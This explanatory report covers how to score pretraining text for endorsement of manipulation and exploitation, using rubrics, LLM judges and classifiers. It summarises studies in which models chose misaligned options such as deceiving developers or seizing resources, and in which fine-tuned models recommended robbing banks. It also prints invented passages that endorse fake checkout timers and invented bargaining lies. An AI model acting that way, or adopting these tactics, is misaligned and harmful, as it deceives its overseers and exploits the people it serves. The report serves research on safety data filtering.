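# Scoring pretraining text for endorsement of manipulation and exploitation: rubrics, LLM judges and distilled classifiers

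## What is being scored, and why would anyone score it?

Developers first train a language model on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text gathered mostly from the web, and then tune it into an assistant. The corpus includes plenty of business and advice writing, such as sales manuals, management blogs, dating tips and guides for landlords. Some of this writing recommends deceiving, pressuring or exploiting people, often in the same even tone as its ordinary advice. Scoring a corpus for endorsement means giving each document a number for how far it endorses such acts in its own voice.

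A *target practice* is the specific manipulative or exploitative act a document deals with, such as putting a fake countdown timer on a sales page. A document's *topic* is what it is about, whatever its author thinks of it. Its *stance* is the position towards the practice expressed in the document's own voice. *Endorsement* is a stance that recommends the practice, approves of it or treats it as acceptable. *Normalisation* is the weakest form of endorsement, in which the author presents the practice as ordinary and leaves out the harm. No published classifier appears to detect exactly this kind of endorsement, so most of the evidence has to come from related problems, and some of it transfers poorly.

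Pretraining corpora are too large for people to score, so a machine has to do it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models that are small by current standards on 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). At roughly three quarters of an English word per token, that is about 375 billion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute around the clock about 2,850 years. By the usual rules of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token and a single pass takes two. A large language model with 70 billion parameters could therefore grade the whole corpus, but it would need over three times as much computation as one of the study's 6.9-billion-parameter models needed to train on it. A classifier with 100 million parameters would need about half a percent of the training computation.

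Researchers usually start by having an *LLM judge* grade a sample of documents. The judge is a large language model prompted with a *rubric*, the written definitions and grade descriptions for the task. Researchers then train a small model, the *distilled classifier*, to reproduce the judge's grades, and run it over the whole corpus. They choose a threshold, the score above which they count a document as endorsing manipulation or exploitation. The classifier also learns to reproduce the judge's mistakes, so someone has to check a share of the grades by hand.

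Mendu and colleagues, in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, built the main tools for scoring a broader kind of harm: a prompt for sorting web pages and a classifier, HarmFormer, for filtering them. Their taxonomy divides harmful pages into "topical" and "toxic" according to intent, which is close to the distinction between topic and stance. Filtering with a classifier can also change what a model learns. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the rest. This cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance performance. That result concerns knowledge, though, and a disposition to exploit customers can't be traced to particular documents the way a recipe can.

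### Polite text and angry text

Two invented passages show why cheaper methods fail. One could come from a guide for online shops:

> Set the checkout timer to fifteen minutes and let it restart for each new visitor. Nothing actually expires, but customers who see a clock decide sooner, and most shops see a healthy rise in completed orders within a week.

The other could come from a consumer forum:

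> These countdown clocks are a scam. The deadline is a lie, the greedy bastards reset it for everyone who opens the page, and people who can't afford the sofa end up buying it at midnight in a panic.

The guide endorses using a countdown timer while conceding that the deadline is false, whereas the complaint condemns the practice. Filtering with a word list that contains *scam*, *lie* and *bastards* removes the complaint but keeps the guide, so a larger share of the remaining text about countdown timers favours them.

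A toxicity classifier, which detects rude or hateful language, would very probably make the same error. Wang and Levy (2024), in *BeanCounter*, point out that most leading toxicity classifiers were trained on web comments or machine-generated sentences about minority groups, and work best on single sentences. The shop guide resembles neither kind of text. Their own dataset, 159 billion tokens of company filings with the US securities regulator, shows that register (the level and style of language) has little to do with honesty. Sentences in it that mention common demographic terms score 59 to 89% lower for toxicity than comparable sentences in a standard web corpus. Yet Wang and Levy also set apart about 308 million tokens from firms known to have committed fraud, which they identified through the regulator's enforcement actions, not the wording of the filings.

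### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 documents, of which 200 actually endorse a target practice. These counts are again invented. The *prevalence* is the share of documents that endorse the practice, here 2%.

| | Endorses | Does not endorse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 90 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,710 | 9,760 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged documents that endorse manipulation or exploitation, here 150 of 240, or 62.5%. *Recall* is the share of endorsing documents that the classifier flags, 150 of 200, or 75%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Here it is 2 × 0.625 × 0.75 / (0.625 + 0.75), or about 0.68. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-endorsing documents that the classifier flags, 90 of 9,800, or 0.9%.

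Accuracy is nearly useless here, because this classifier gets 98.6% of documents right and one that never flagged anything would get 98%. The false-positive rate can also mislead. The classifier wrongly flags only 0.9% of non-endorsing documents, but these outnumber endorsing ones by 49 to 1, so they make up more than a third of the documents it flags. On a corpus where only 0.2% of documents endorse manipulation or exploitation, the same classifier's precision drops to about 14%.

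The right threshold depends on which kind of mistake is worse. Tice and colleagues wanted to remove text about AI from a corpus and cared only about catching all of it, so they wrote a blocklist of terms and combinations of terms and tuned it for recall. They aimed to catch all 230 documents about hostile AI or other non-human minds in a labelled set of 529, while flagging under 10% of the corpus. The final list flagged 9.30% of pretraining data, including a news report on a university discussion of military ethics and a podcast excerpt that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. Tice and colleagues say such a filter would probably not suit production use.

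### What text about AI does to a model

They built that blocklist for the most direct experiment so far on whether the attitudes in pretraining text carry over to the finished model. They hypothesized that a model trained on many stories of treacherous AI will behave treacherously when told that it is an AI. To test this, they trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. One version was trained on unfiltered data, and another on data from which the blocklist had removed most AI text. The other two were trained on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes situation. The AI chooses the bad action in one version's documents and the good action in the other's.

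The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or seizing resources. Tice and colleagues had synthetic documents written for 2,671 of the scenarios, but not for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether the effect would spread. Afterwards all four models went through the same post-training, the tuning that makes a model an assistant. The figures give the percentage of misaligned choices. Those for the post-trained models were measured with a prompt telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

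| Pretraining data | Before post-training | Before post-training, held-back questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| AI text filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Negative documents added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Positive documents added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The main result is in the bottom row, and it is a large effect for 1% of the data. The two rows above it are more relevant to anyone planning to delete endorsing documents. The filter removed both friendly and hostile treatments of a topic, so its 14-point gain is little evidence about the effect of removing a stance while keeping the topic. The negative documents raised misaligned choices by 6 points but had no effect on the held-back questions, and after post-training the model trained on them did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier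 for post-training to target. But when they added the negative documents late, during midtraining or in a short final stage, the harm persisted after post-training, at 42 to 43% against 34%.

Adding good text also worked better than removing bad text. With the positive documents already added, filtering lowered the post-trained rate from 9% to 7%, which Tice and colleagues judged too small a gain for the complexity of filtering at scale. Some of the positive documents' success must come from their similarity to the test, since stories about virtuous AI characters worked much less well. Results on the held-back questions partly address this concern, though those questions also cover the standard risks from AI. The models were small, each condition had only one training run, and adding the positive documents lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

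One side measurement, a multiple-choice personality test, comes closer to business manipulation. It covered Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, with items such as whether it is acceptable to destroy someone's business in revenge. Before post-training, the filtered model scored worse on these traits than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues think it had learned too little about how an AI should behave and drifted towards random answers. Post-training removed most of the differences.

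### Bad advice in fine-tuning

The other line of evidence comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small dataset. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result from ordinary bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including personal finance and career development, and paired them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong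 answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which gives some reason to worry about polite text, although the grading may explain some of the difference, since absurd responses counted as incoherent.

Fine-tuning on risky financial advice has become a standard way to produce the effect because Turner and colleagues released a dataset of such advice in 2025. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes answers in this kind of data as recommending that people put emergency funds into volatile assets or speculate with borrowed money. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned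 their four models on Turner's datasets, all four became misaligned, including the one pretrained on positive documents.

In the fine-tuning data, the assistant harms the person who asked, whereas a guide to fake timers helps its reader and harms somebody else. Nobody has shown that a model generalises from the two in the same way. This is one reason these results don't prove that a corpus full of slick sales advice will produce a dishonest model.

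Benign text can also weaken the effect of harmful text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on an even mixture of bad advice and ordinary chat. Only the one trained on risky financial advice showed a significant effect, at 18%. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 benign examples could undo the misalignment from insecure code. In a pretraining corpus, documents that endorse manipulation or exploitation are mixed with vastly more text of other kinds.

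The hardest objection to answer is that language models wrote the datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues also tried human-written material, including vulnerable code and wrong mathematical answers, and saw under 1% misalignment after excluding models that had become incoherent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that control the effect in four open models. Their candidates included features that respond to manipulation strategies. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates the controlling features. Fine-tuning on the retrieved documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. Bad content on a web page was not enough, so either the format of an assistant's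 reply or the phrasing of machine-written text matters. The experiment fine-tuned models on a tiny amount of text compared with pretraining, so it leaves open what billions of tokens might do.

Some evidence suggests that grading training data can predict how much it will misalign a model. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that examples within one bad dataset differ in how misaligned they are, and that the worse ones shift the model further. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rate how coherently and how broadly a dataset pushes towards misbehaviour, then combined the ratings with statistics on the failure in question and the model. Their forecasts ranked cases correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 48 to 65% for leading models asked directly for a forecast. When they used the ratings to clean a real chat dataset, the resulting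 models mostly did better on multiple-choice tests but showed little improvement in open-ended conversation.

### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have added manipulative business or advice text to pretraining data, or removed it, and then measured how the model treats people. The closest is BeanCounter, in which Wang and Levy continued pretraining two models on company filings and found 18 to 33% less toxic output and better results on financial tasks. But toxicity is the wrong measure here, as the shop guide shows, and filings that executives must certify at legal risk are very different from a hustler's blog.

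*Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) uses ordinary prose, in a corpus of long, carefully reasoned writing about decisions, built around the shared welfare of people, the biosphere and AI. After continued pretraining on this corpus, a 7-billion-parameter model found the cooperative option in 33 of 40 scenarios, up from 22. Training on a matched corpus of similar writing without the welfare content produced a score of 17. The drop from 22 to 17 could easily be chance in a single run, but the gap between 33 and 17 suggests that the welfare content caused the gain. Such gains may not last. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that a model mid-trained for compassion towards animals fell from 60.2% to 35.7% on a compassion test after tuning for general helpfulness, while tuning on code left the score about the same.

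Researchers who filter for dangerous knowledge expect their methods to work for a model's character too, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) states this only as a hypothesis. It is still a hypothesis for business and advice text. Testing it at small scale would be fairly cheap, since Tice and colleagues put the cost of each of their models at about $35,000.

For now, the better reason to score a corpus is to find out what is in it. Nobody knows what share of business writing on the web recommends deceiving customers, and a classifier with known error rates could estimate it even if no pages are deleted. Deleting pages also carries a risk. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. It warns that pretraining filters permit "the targeted suppression of information", and that anyone who filters public data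 also shapes the models of other developers who train on it without knowing it was filtered. The warning applies especially to stance scores, because a tool that separates approval of a sales tactic from criticism of it could, with a different rubric, separate approval of a government from criticism of it.

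## What counts as manipulation or exploitation in business and advice writing?

If a rubric doesn't define "manipulation", the judge has to supply its own definition, and philosophers have never agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) groups most proposed definitions into three rough families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. Each covers some manipulative sales tactics but misses others, so a workable criterion has to combine more than one.

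Two cases show this. One is the checkout timer from the shop guide, which restarts for every visitor. The other, also invented, is a kitchen salesman who has sat at a couple's table for three hours. Everything he has told them is true, but he has mentioned that his month depends on this order, he sighs whenever they hesitate, and he shows no sign of leaving.

### Two tactics, four accounts

Taken literally, *bypassing reason* means the kind of influence people imagine subliminal advertising or hypnosis to have, and neither tactic qualifies. A shopper who hurries because of the clock is reasoning from a false premise, and the couple know why they are signing. A looser version counts any non-rational influence, which is too broad. The encyclopedia's counterexamples include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview. In business writing, this version would count all advice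 on shop lighting as manipulation.

A related but narrower account treats manipulation as *hidden influence*. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The timer fits this definition, because shoppers see the clock but don't know that it means nothing. The salesman doesn't fit, since he hides neither his methods nor his aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection, using nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples of manipulation that is hard not to notice. Still, the account is practical for scoring documents, because sales advice is written for the seller and often has to state what the customer mustn't find out. When a document says "Nothing actually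 expires", the judge doesn't have to guess what is being hidden.

*Trickery* accounts define manipulation as deceiving people or causing other faulty states of mind, such as unwarranted fear or excessive guilt. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as offering "bad reasons, disguised as good". The timer clearly fits this account. The salesman fits only partly, because the couple may feel guiltier than they should, but nagging alone need not cause false beliefs or unwarranted emotions.

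Philosophers also disagree about whose standard decides whether a reason is bad. Mills goes by what the manipulator knows, while others want an objective standard. If a man sincerely but wrongly believes that his supplement cures arthritis and writes a sales script for it, he is a manipulator only by the objective standard. Applying that standard would require the judge to assess the medical claim as well as the text. Going by what the author evidently knows is easier because the evidence is in the text, but it misses people who sincerely promote false cures.

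*Pressure* accounts place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. An early example, from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, is a patient who takes a drug mainly because the doctor would otherwise be upset. The kitchen salesman clearly fits this account. But a genuine sale that ends on Sunday also pressures people. Joel Rudinow dealt with this problem in 1978 by counting influence as manipulative only if it involves either deception or pressure that plays on a supposed weakness in the target.

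The encyclopedia objects that the "or" does not explain what the two halves have in common. That is a fair objection to a theory, but a rubric can be useful without answering it. Anne Barnhill, whom the entry cites, argues that in applied ethics, naming the specific feature that makes an influence objectionable often matters more than agreeing on a definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is good enough for the legal right against manipulation that he proposes.

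In that spirit, two questions could stand in for a definition. Nobody has tested them as rubric wording.

- Would the tactic stop working if the target knew what the author tells the reader? The fake timer would, and a real deadline wouldn't.
- Does the tactic work by making refusal tiring, shameful or costly for reasons unrelated to the offer? This one catches the salesman.

A yes to either question is enough, but the first needs an exception. A buyer who keeps her top price to herself also depends on the seller's ignorance, yet few people would call that manipulation. The first question therefore covers silence about what the other person will pay or receive, but not silence about one's own limits and plans.

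Neither question is about whether the tactic is wrong. Allen Wood, another philosopher in the encyclopedia's survey, argues that words like "manipulation" and "exploitation" should refer to objective facts, which moral argument can then start from. An LLM judge is also likely to be more consistent in deciding whether a page recommends a false deadline than in deciding whether doing so is immoral.

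A definition of manipulation that leaves out morality covers some harmless behaviour. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, counts soothing someone's insecurities to ease a conversation as manipulation, and denies that manipulation is typically bad. Such tips are common in advice columns. To exclude them, the label also requires that the tactic serve the person using it at the target's expense. This requirement also excludes a surgeon who, for the patient's own good, quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. It narrows the label for convenience and doesn't imply that well-meant manipulation is acceptable, since most people think that it can be wrong too.

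### Unfair deals that both sides want

Wertheimer and Zwolinski (2001), in *Exploitation*, define exploiting others as taking unfair advantage of them. The current version of this Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Exploitation* (2001), keeps the definition and says the hard part is explaining what makes a deal unfair. It also separates harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from exploitation that benefits both sides.

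A deal can benefit both sides and still look exploitative, as in an example John Locke gave in 1661. A ship in distress needs an anchor, which normally sells for, say, 100 pounds. The seller asks the captain for 5,000 because he knows the captain will have to pay. The captain agrees and is better off than he would be without an anchor. So consent and mutual gain can't be enough to clear a practice under a rubric.

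If the seller was free to keep his anchor, and keeping it would have left the captain worse off, it is hard to see how selling it at a steep price could be the greater wrong. Some philosophers conclude that many such deals aren't wrong at all. Locke answered that the just price is the going market price. In his view, a merchant may charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a near-famine than in Ostend, provided buyers can afford it, because the price there is high for everybody, but he may not charge one person more because of that person's particular distress.

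This translates well into asking whether a document tells the reader to set prices or terms by how desperate an individual is. A guide that tells landlords to raise rents to the local average passes, but one that tells them to raise rents most for families with children in the middle of a school year, because they can't easily move, fails. Locke's rule doesn't cover cases where a whole market depends on desperate people, as in some high-cost lending, because the going rate is itself the problem. For such markets, the judge would have to look for advice to seek out borrowers who can't compare offers or can't refuse.

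The rubric has to exclude Karl Marx's theory that capitalism exploits workers as a class because they must sell their labour for less than the value of what they produce. Whatever the theory's merits, a rubric built on it would mark every guide to hiring as an endorsement of exploitation, and its labels would not distinguish a payroll manual from a scheme for withholding wages. The encyclopedia calls this kind of exploitation structural and contrasts it with the transactional kind, which is a property of a particular deal. Only the transactional kind is useful for scoring documents.

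### The practices and their legitimate neighbours

The proposed list below comes from applying these tests to common business advice. Each practice resembles a lawful, or at least ordinary, one that writers describe in much the same words.

| Target practice | Include advice to | Exclude advice to |
|---|---|---|
| False scarcity | Invent a deadline or a low stock count | Announce a real deadline or true stock level |
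| False product claims | State as fact what the seller knows is untrue | Boast in terms nobody takes literally (puffery) |
| Hidden fees | Hold back a compulsory charge until the buyer is about to pay | Charge for real extras and show the price early |
| Obstructed cancellation | Make leaving so laborious that customers give up | Ask why they are leaving, or make an offer to stay |
| Wearing people down | Use guilt, shame or exhaustion to get a yes | Follow up, and stop when asked |
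| Targeting distress | Seek out grieving, indebted or frightened people because they accept worse terms | Sell people in trouble something they need on the usual terms |
| Bluffing in negotiation | Invent rival offers or other facts the other side relies on | Bargain hard, keep one's limit private, walk away |
| Misclassifying workers | Call staff contractors to avoid what employees are owed, while controlling them like employees | Hire people who really run their own business |

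Obstructed cancellation is an example of what Sunstein calls "sludge", which means deliberately making an action harder than necessary so that people don't take it. An example of targeting distress comes from *Online Manipulation* (2019), which cites journalists who found that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". A marketing guide that recommended targeting teenagers this way would belong on the list even if every advertisement were truthful.

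Misclassifying employees as contractors is a less clear case than the others because the worker may know exactly what is happening, so it need not involve deception. It still belongs here because the employer uses someone's need for work to shift costs onto them. It is also hard to detect, since an article on engaging freelancers may not show whether they are really independent. The judge should count a document only when the text makes the misclassification clear, for example by explaining how to keep drivers on fixed shifts while listing them as independent in the paperwork.

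Countdown timers raise the same problem. Many marketing pages include advice such as "add a countdown to your checkout" without specifying whether the deadline is real. Flagging all of these pages would catch a lot of honest advice, while flagging none would miss shops known in the trade for fake deadlines. On balance, the judge should flag a page only if there is some sign in the text that the deadline is false, because otherwise the score would rest on a guess.

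A rubric should avoid the old dispute over whether image advertising is manipulative. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", and some philosophers agree, at least about advertising that conveys no information. Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips argued from a large body of evidence that critics overestimate its power. The rubric should not flag advice to photograph a product beside happy people, because otherwise the classifier would mostly detect marketing.

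### What the law can and can't settle

Regulators have drawn similar lines, and their wording has held up against decades of lawyers' attempts to get around it. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. The Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

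The European Union's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading practices and also aggressive ones, such as harassment and undue influence. It has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. One is falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to rush the consumer into a decision, so the EU bans the shop guide's timer outright.

The online version is *dark patterns*, a term FTC staff used in a 2022 report for designs that trick or manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise have made. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to build interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely. Regulators therefore cover both deception and pressure, which is close to Rudinow's "or". Their tests also support some of the exclusions in the table, because a reasonable consumer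 doesn't take "the best coffee in town" as a statement of fact and can avoid an optional extra whose price is visible.

Legality is a poor criterion, though. A web page rarely indicates which country's law applies, or whether that law has changed since the page was written. The EU directive also protects only consumers, so it doesn't cover lies between companies. US law is surprisingly permissive about such lies, as an example in *A Lie Is a Lie* (Sherwood, 2021) shows.

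Zach sells packaging machines, and his boss is so eager to sell the first one that she would almost give it away. When a customer, Abe, asks for a discount, Zach falsely says that other customers are very interested and that his boss won't allow discounts. They settle on 20% off. Courts have very rarely treated invented outside interest as fraud, according to a legal scholar whom Sherwood cites, and the American professional conduct rules for lawyers exempt statements about acceptable settlement terms. Zach is probably safe legally, but his lie about other customers still counts under the table's test because Abe had every reason to rely on it.

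### Carr's defence of bluffing

Albert Carr's "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968, is close to the hardest case a scorer could meet, because it openly defends deception in respectable prose and in a respectable journal. Business ethics courses have assigned it ever since. Carr compared business to poker and argued that it has its own ethics, distinct from those of private life, and that the law sets the rules of the game. *A Critique of “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”* (Kirkpatrick, 2002) quotes him as saying that bluffing includes "conscious misstatements, concealment of pertinent facts, or exaggeration", and that an executive who refuses to bluff is at a heavy disadvantage.

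Kirkpatrick, a marketing professor, rejects the comparison of business to a card game. He argues that a card player wins by outsmarting an opponent, whereas a business earns money by supplying what customers want, and a negotiation succeeds when both sides gain. He also denies that whatever is legal is moral, since laws can be unjust and plenty of immoral behaviour is legal. He says neither side in a negotiation has to tell the other its limit, so keeping quiet about it isn't dishonest, and the table uses this distinction.

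But Kirkpatrick goes further than the table shows. If a seller bluffs to squeeze out a buyer's top price, he says, the buyer may protect that price with any statement, even a lie, and remain honest. So this critique of bluffing endorses one kind of lie. A judge that gives the whole paper a single grade will get something wrong, which is a good reason to ask about each practice separately.

Sherwood argues against the wider view that lying in negotiation is less wrong than lying elsewhere. He identifies five arguments for it, based on consent, self-defence, the greater good, duty to one's employer or client, and practicality, and rejects them all. The consent argument is that negotiators, like poker players, have all accepted that they may lie and be lied to. Sherwood replies that if this were so, saying it aloud should make no difference. Yet it would be strange for both parties to open a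 negotiation by announcing that they would lie.

I don't think that settles the argument, as people do play games in which everyone has openly agreed to lie, and the lies still work because nobody knows which statements are false. A defender can also make a weaker claim, that anyone who knowingly haggles with a car dealer takes the risk of being lied to about the dealer's lowest price. That claim covers much less than Carr wanted, since it doesn't excuse lies about the brakes or lies to a customer who doesn't know a game is under way.

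Dees and Cramton (1991) offer another partial defence in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*. They argue that moral obligations rest on trust that others will follow the same rules, and weaken where there are no grounds for that trust. They apply this to deception about one's settlement preferences, a practice many people are ambivalent about.

Such lies are common. Sherwood describes a simulation in which 96 business students were buying a car part that they knew would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier asked how long the contract was likely to last, 2% told the truth, 43% concealed it and 55% lied. In a British survey that included six kinds of lie, people rated lying about one's finances when negotiating for a new car as the second least wrong, less wrong than falsely telling a waiter that the soup is too cold. *Bluffs, Lies, and Consequences*, a study of buyers and suppliers,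 found that people taken in by a bluff were angry with themselves but willing to keep negotiating with the bluffer, while people taken in by a lie were angry with the liar and unwilling to continue. An LLM judge is trained on text written by people with these attitudes and may well score such lies leniently, so the rubric has to state its rule on bluffing explicitly.

The rule should count inventing another bidder as manipulation, but not staying silent about one's limit. Sherwood and several philosophers disagree about a direct lie about that limit ("I can't go above 400"), so it should have its own tag that people who use the scores can include or drop.

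### Should a reasoned defence score like a sales manual?

Carr's essay should at least count as an endorsement under the definition, because he recommends deception in his own voice. That remains true even though he argues well and admits that private morality forbids it. A scorer that passed the essay because of its polite tone would repeat the toxicity filter's mistake.

Still, Carr calls deception deception, so a reader can see what is at stake and disagree. The shop guide mentions that nothing expires and moves on to completed orders without calling this deceptive. But Carr also supplies a principle that would excuse nearly anything legal, whereas the guide teaches only one trick.

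Sherwood quotes several academics who defend some form of bluffing, and a filter that removed their arguments along with Carr's essay would also leave the corpus full of rebuttals to arguments it no longer contained. The sensible course is to score the essay as an endorsement and record separately that it argues its case and answers objections. Researchers can then count it when estimating how much business writing favours deception, and still keep it when deleting sales manuals.

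Carr's essay also makes descriptive claims that don't endorse anything on their own. A university teaching outline, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, lists them separately from his moral conclusions: typical business practice breaks the rules of ordinary morality, many or most business people accept this, and success requires it. A sociologist who deplored these practices could make the same claims. Carr concludes from them that the practices are acceptable, and the judge has to check whether a document draws the same conclusion.

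## How can a scorer tell endorsement from mention?

An LLM judge has to decide whether each document discusses a target practice and which side its author takes. The topic doesn't determine the author's position. For example, people who sell countdown timers that restart and people who campaign against them often use the same words, so a classifier that responds only to the subject will flag both groups' writing.

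A filter that treats mention as endorsement can remove more acceptable text than harmful text. Mendu and colleagues had a judge sort three million web pages by whether they promote harms such as hate, fraud and self-harm or only discuss them. In FineWeb, a web corpus already filtered for quality, 3.9% of pages promoted a harm and 10.6% discussed one. Deleting every page on these subjects would have removed nearly three acceptable pages for each harmful one. In C4, another filtered corpus, the ratio was over three to one. Nobody appears to have done the same count for manipulative business practices.

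### One clock, six passages

The passages below are invented. Each is about a checkout countdown that restarts when it runs out, so the deadline is clearly false.

| Source | Passage |
|---|---|
| Tip | If shoppers leave without paying, add a countdown that starts again when it reaches zero. It works better than a discount and costs you nothing. |
| Set-up guide | Open the timer settings and choose fifteen minutes. Under "When the timer ends", select "Restart". Then load the page in a private window and check that the clock is running. |
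| Trade overview | A restarting countdown is now standard at checkout, along with free returns and a chat window. Shoppers expect one. |
| News report | The retailer's countdown restarted whenever it ran out, according to court papers. A former manager called it "the best thing we ever did for sales". |
| Shoppers' guide | To test a countdown, let it run out, or load the page in a private window. If the clock starts again, the deadline is false and you can take your time. |
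| Opinion column | A shop whose countdown restarts is lying to its customers about the deadline. Designers should refuse to build one. |

The tip, the set-up guide and the trade overview endorse the practice. The news report takes no side, while the shoppers' guide and the column oppose it. To score these texts correctly, a judge has to notice who is speaking, whom the author instructs, what the author assumes and whether the author names a harm.

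The manager quoted in the news report gives the warmest praise in the table, and the reporter neither adopts nor disputes it. If the reporter had added that other shops could learn from this, the same quotation would have become evidence of endorsement.

The set-up guide contains no praise, so a sentiment classifier would label it neutral. It also resembles the shoppers' guide, since both use the imperative and have the reader load a page in a private window and watch the clock. But the set-up guide is written for the shop owner who runs the timer, not the shopper who faces it. An author who teaches a shop owner to restart the clock treats doing so as acceptable, which is enough for endorsement.

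The company's manuals may describe every option, and the person who wrote this page may have had no opinion about timers. That is a reason to grade the page as a weaker endorsement than the tip, but not a good reason to call it neutral, because then a manual for any deception would pass as long as its author left out the sales talk. Mendu and colleagues similarly count detailed guides to financial fraud as harmful, but tutorials in ethical hacking as acceptable discussion. Both teach a technique, but an ethical hacker breaks into a system with its owner's permission.

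The trade overview is harder to score because its author neither recommends nor teaches anything, and "standard" can mean either common or accepted. Two other details make it an endorsement. "Shoppers expect one" presupposes that a shop should supply a countdown, and the comparison with free returns presents the false deadline as a service. If the author had written instead that a restarting countdown is now common at checkout and that few shoppers realise it restarts, the claim about how many shops use one would be much the same, but the reader would learn what the shops are hiding and the sentence would not excuse it.

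Naming a harm usually indicates criticism, as in the column, but an author can name a harm and dismiss it ("It's a bit of a fib, but everybody does it"). Who suffers the harm also matters. A consultant who warns that regular customers may notice the restart and complain, or that a regulator may fine the shop, is protecting the seller and still advising the shop to run the timer, only more carefully. A critic, meanwhile, can admit that fake deadlines raise sales, since that explains why shops use them. A judge that took every claim of effectiveness as approval would mistake this criticism for endorsement.

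### Quoted words

Philosophers distinguish between *using* words and *mentioning* them. Someone who writes that bananas have a peel uses the word "bananas", and someone who writes that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can make this distinction in replies to hate speech and misinformation. Each pair they used contained a harmful post and a reply that rebuts it, typically while repeating a few of its words.

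GPT-4, the most accurate of the three OpenAI models tested on this, mistook mention for use in 20.0% of replies to hate speech and 23.4% of replies to misinformation. When asked directly whether a text was hateful or misinforming, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate speech and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, compared with 4.5% of the rest, which suggests that the first error often leads to the second. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these rates are out of date, but the pattern is worth checking for in any new judge.

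GPT-4 seems to have been most likely to misclassify calm critics. Among replies to misinformation, it wrongly flagged 25.0% of those with quotation marks and 9.8% of those without. The replies it classified correctly contained more words like "fake" and "lying", while the ones it got wrong contained more words like "vaccine" and "please". If the same holds for business writing, a judge will recognise an angry customer as a critic but misread a law review article that quotes sales manuals at length as endorsing them.

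Gligorić and colleagues then added to the prompt definitions of use and mention, a statement that quoting hateful language to rebut it isn't hateful, worked examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. False alarms fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. The share of harmful material the model caught fell only slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6% for hateful posts and from 92.0% to 89.6% for misinformation. The examples alone or the instruction alone helped less. On the weaker GPT-3.5, however, the full prompt cut the amount of misinformation caught by more than a quarter, so anyone who adds such an instruction should measure how much harmful material their model still catches.

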